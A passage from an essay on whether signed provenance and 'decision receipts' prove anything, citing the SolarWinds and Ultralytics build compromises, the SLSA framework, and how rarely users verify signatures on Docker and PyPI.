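Suppose Dockside's clerk signed for the delivery without opening the boxes, and they contained scrap. The evidence would still meet all four conditions. The director would have approved the payment in good faith, the bank would have made it, and the auditor's table would look the same.

In 2020, attackers who had broken into SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, placed a program on its build server. When the server compiled the company's Orion product, the program replaced one of its source files with a version containing a back door. SolarWinds then signed the compiled update with its own key, so customers' computers correctly verified that it came from SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

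One response to such attacks is build provenance, a signed record of which source code a build service used and how it turned that code into a package. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades how well the build service protects this record. Farley maps acta receipts to SLSA and claims that a chain of receipts from an agent that builds software can meet the first two levels.

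A malicious package can also have genuine provenance. In December 2024, attackers exploited a flaw in the automated build of Ultralytics, a popular Python package for image recognition, to plant code in a cache that the build reused. Two releases went out with a hidden cryptocurrency miner. The project's own build process had published both, so they had valid signed attestations on PyPI, the Python package index. The attestations correctly named the project's repository and build process, although the malicious code wasn't in the repository.

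Defenders of provenance reply that it narrows down the source of a fault. A few days later, the attackers used a stolen upload password to publish two more malicious releases, which had no attestations. Investigators could therefore tell that the first pair had come through the build process and the second had bypassed it, so they knew to look for a flaw in the build behind the first pair and to cancel the password used for the second. SLSA's third level also requires a build service to prevent one build from poisoning a cache that another build uses, which addresses the weakness behind the first pair.

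That reply is convincing for investigations, but it is less help to someone who has already installed the miner. Similarly, with the invoice, if the boxes contain scrap, the auditor can go straight to Dockside because Dockside signed the false statement, but the manufacturer has still lost $240,000.

### How often anyone checks

All of this assumes that somebody runs the check, and experience with software distribution is discouraging. Docker, whose public registry distributes packaged applications called images, offered a feature that verified an image's signature before use. When Docker began retiring the feature in 2025, it reported that fewer than 0.05% of image downloads used it.

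People often couldn't have verified the signatures even if they had tried. PyPI stopped accepting signatures in the older PGP format in May 2023, after an audit of the previous three years. Developers had uploaded about 50,000 signatures made with 1,069 keys, but only 36% of the keys could be used for a meaningful check. Many of the others weren't on the major public key servers.

For popular software, a few careful users may be enough. If 0.05% of recipients check and 10,000 people receive the same forged file, the chance that at least one of them checks is

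1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

That person can warn everyone else. But a receipt for a supplier's invoice may have only one outside reader. If she checks as rarely as the average Docker user, the chance that anyone checks the receipt is 0.05%.

There is no comparable figure for decision receipts. Farley reported more than 10,000 downloads a month for software that supports the acta format, but downloads don't show how many receipts anyone verified. The auditor's firm can avoid relying on her diligence by having its software run the procedure whenever a client's file arrives and show her the table before the receipts.
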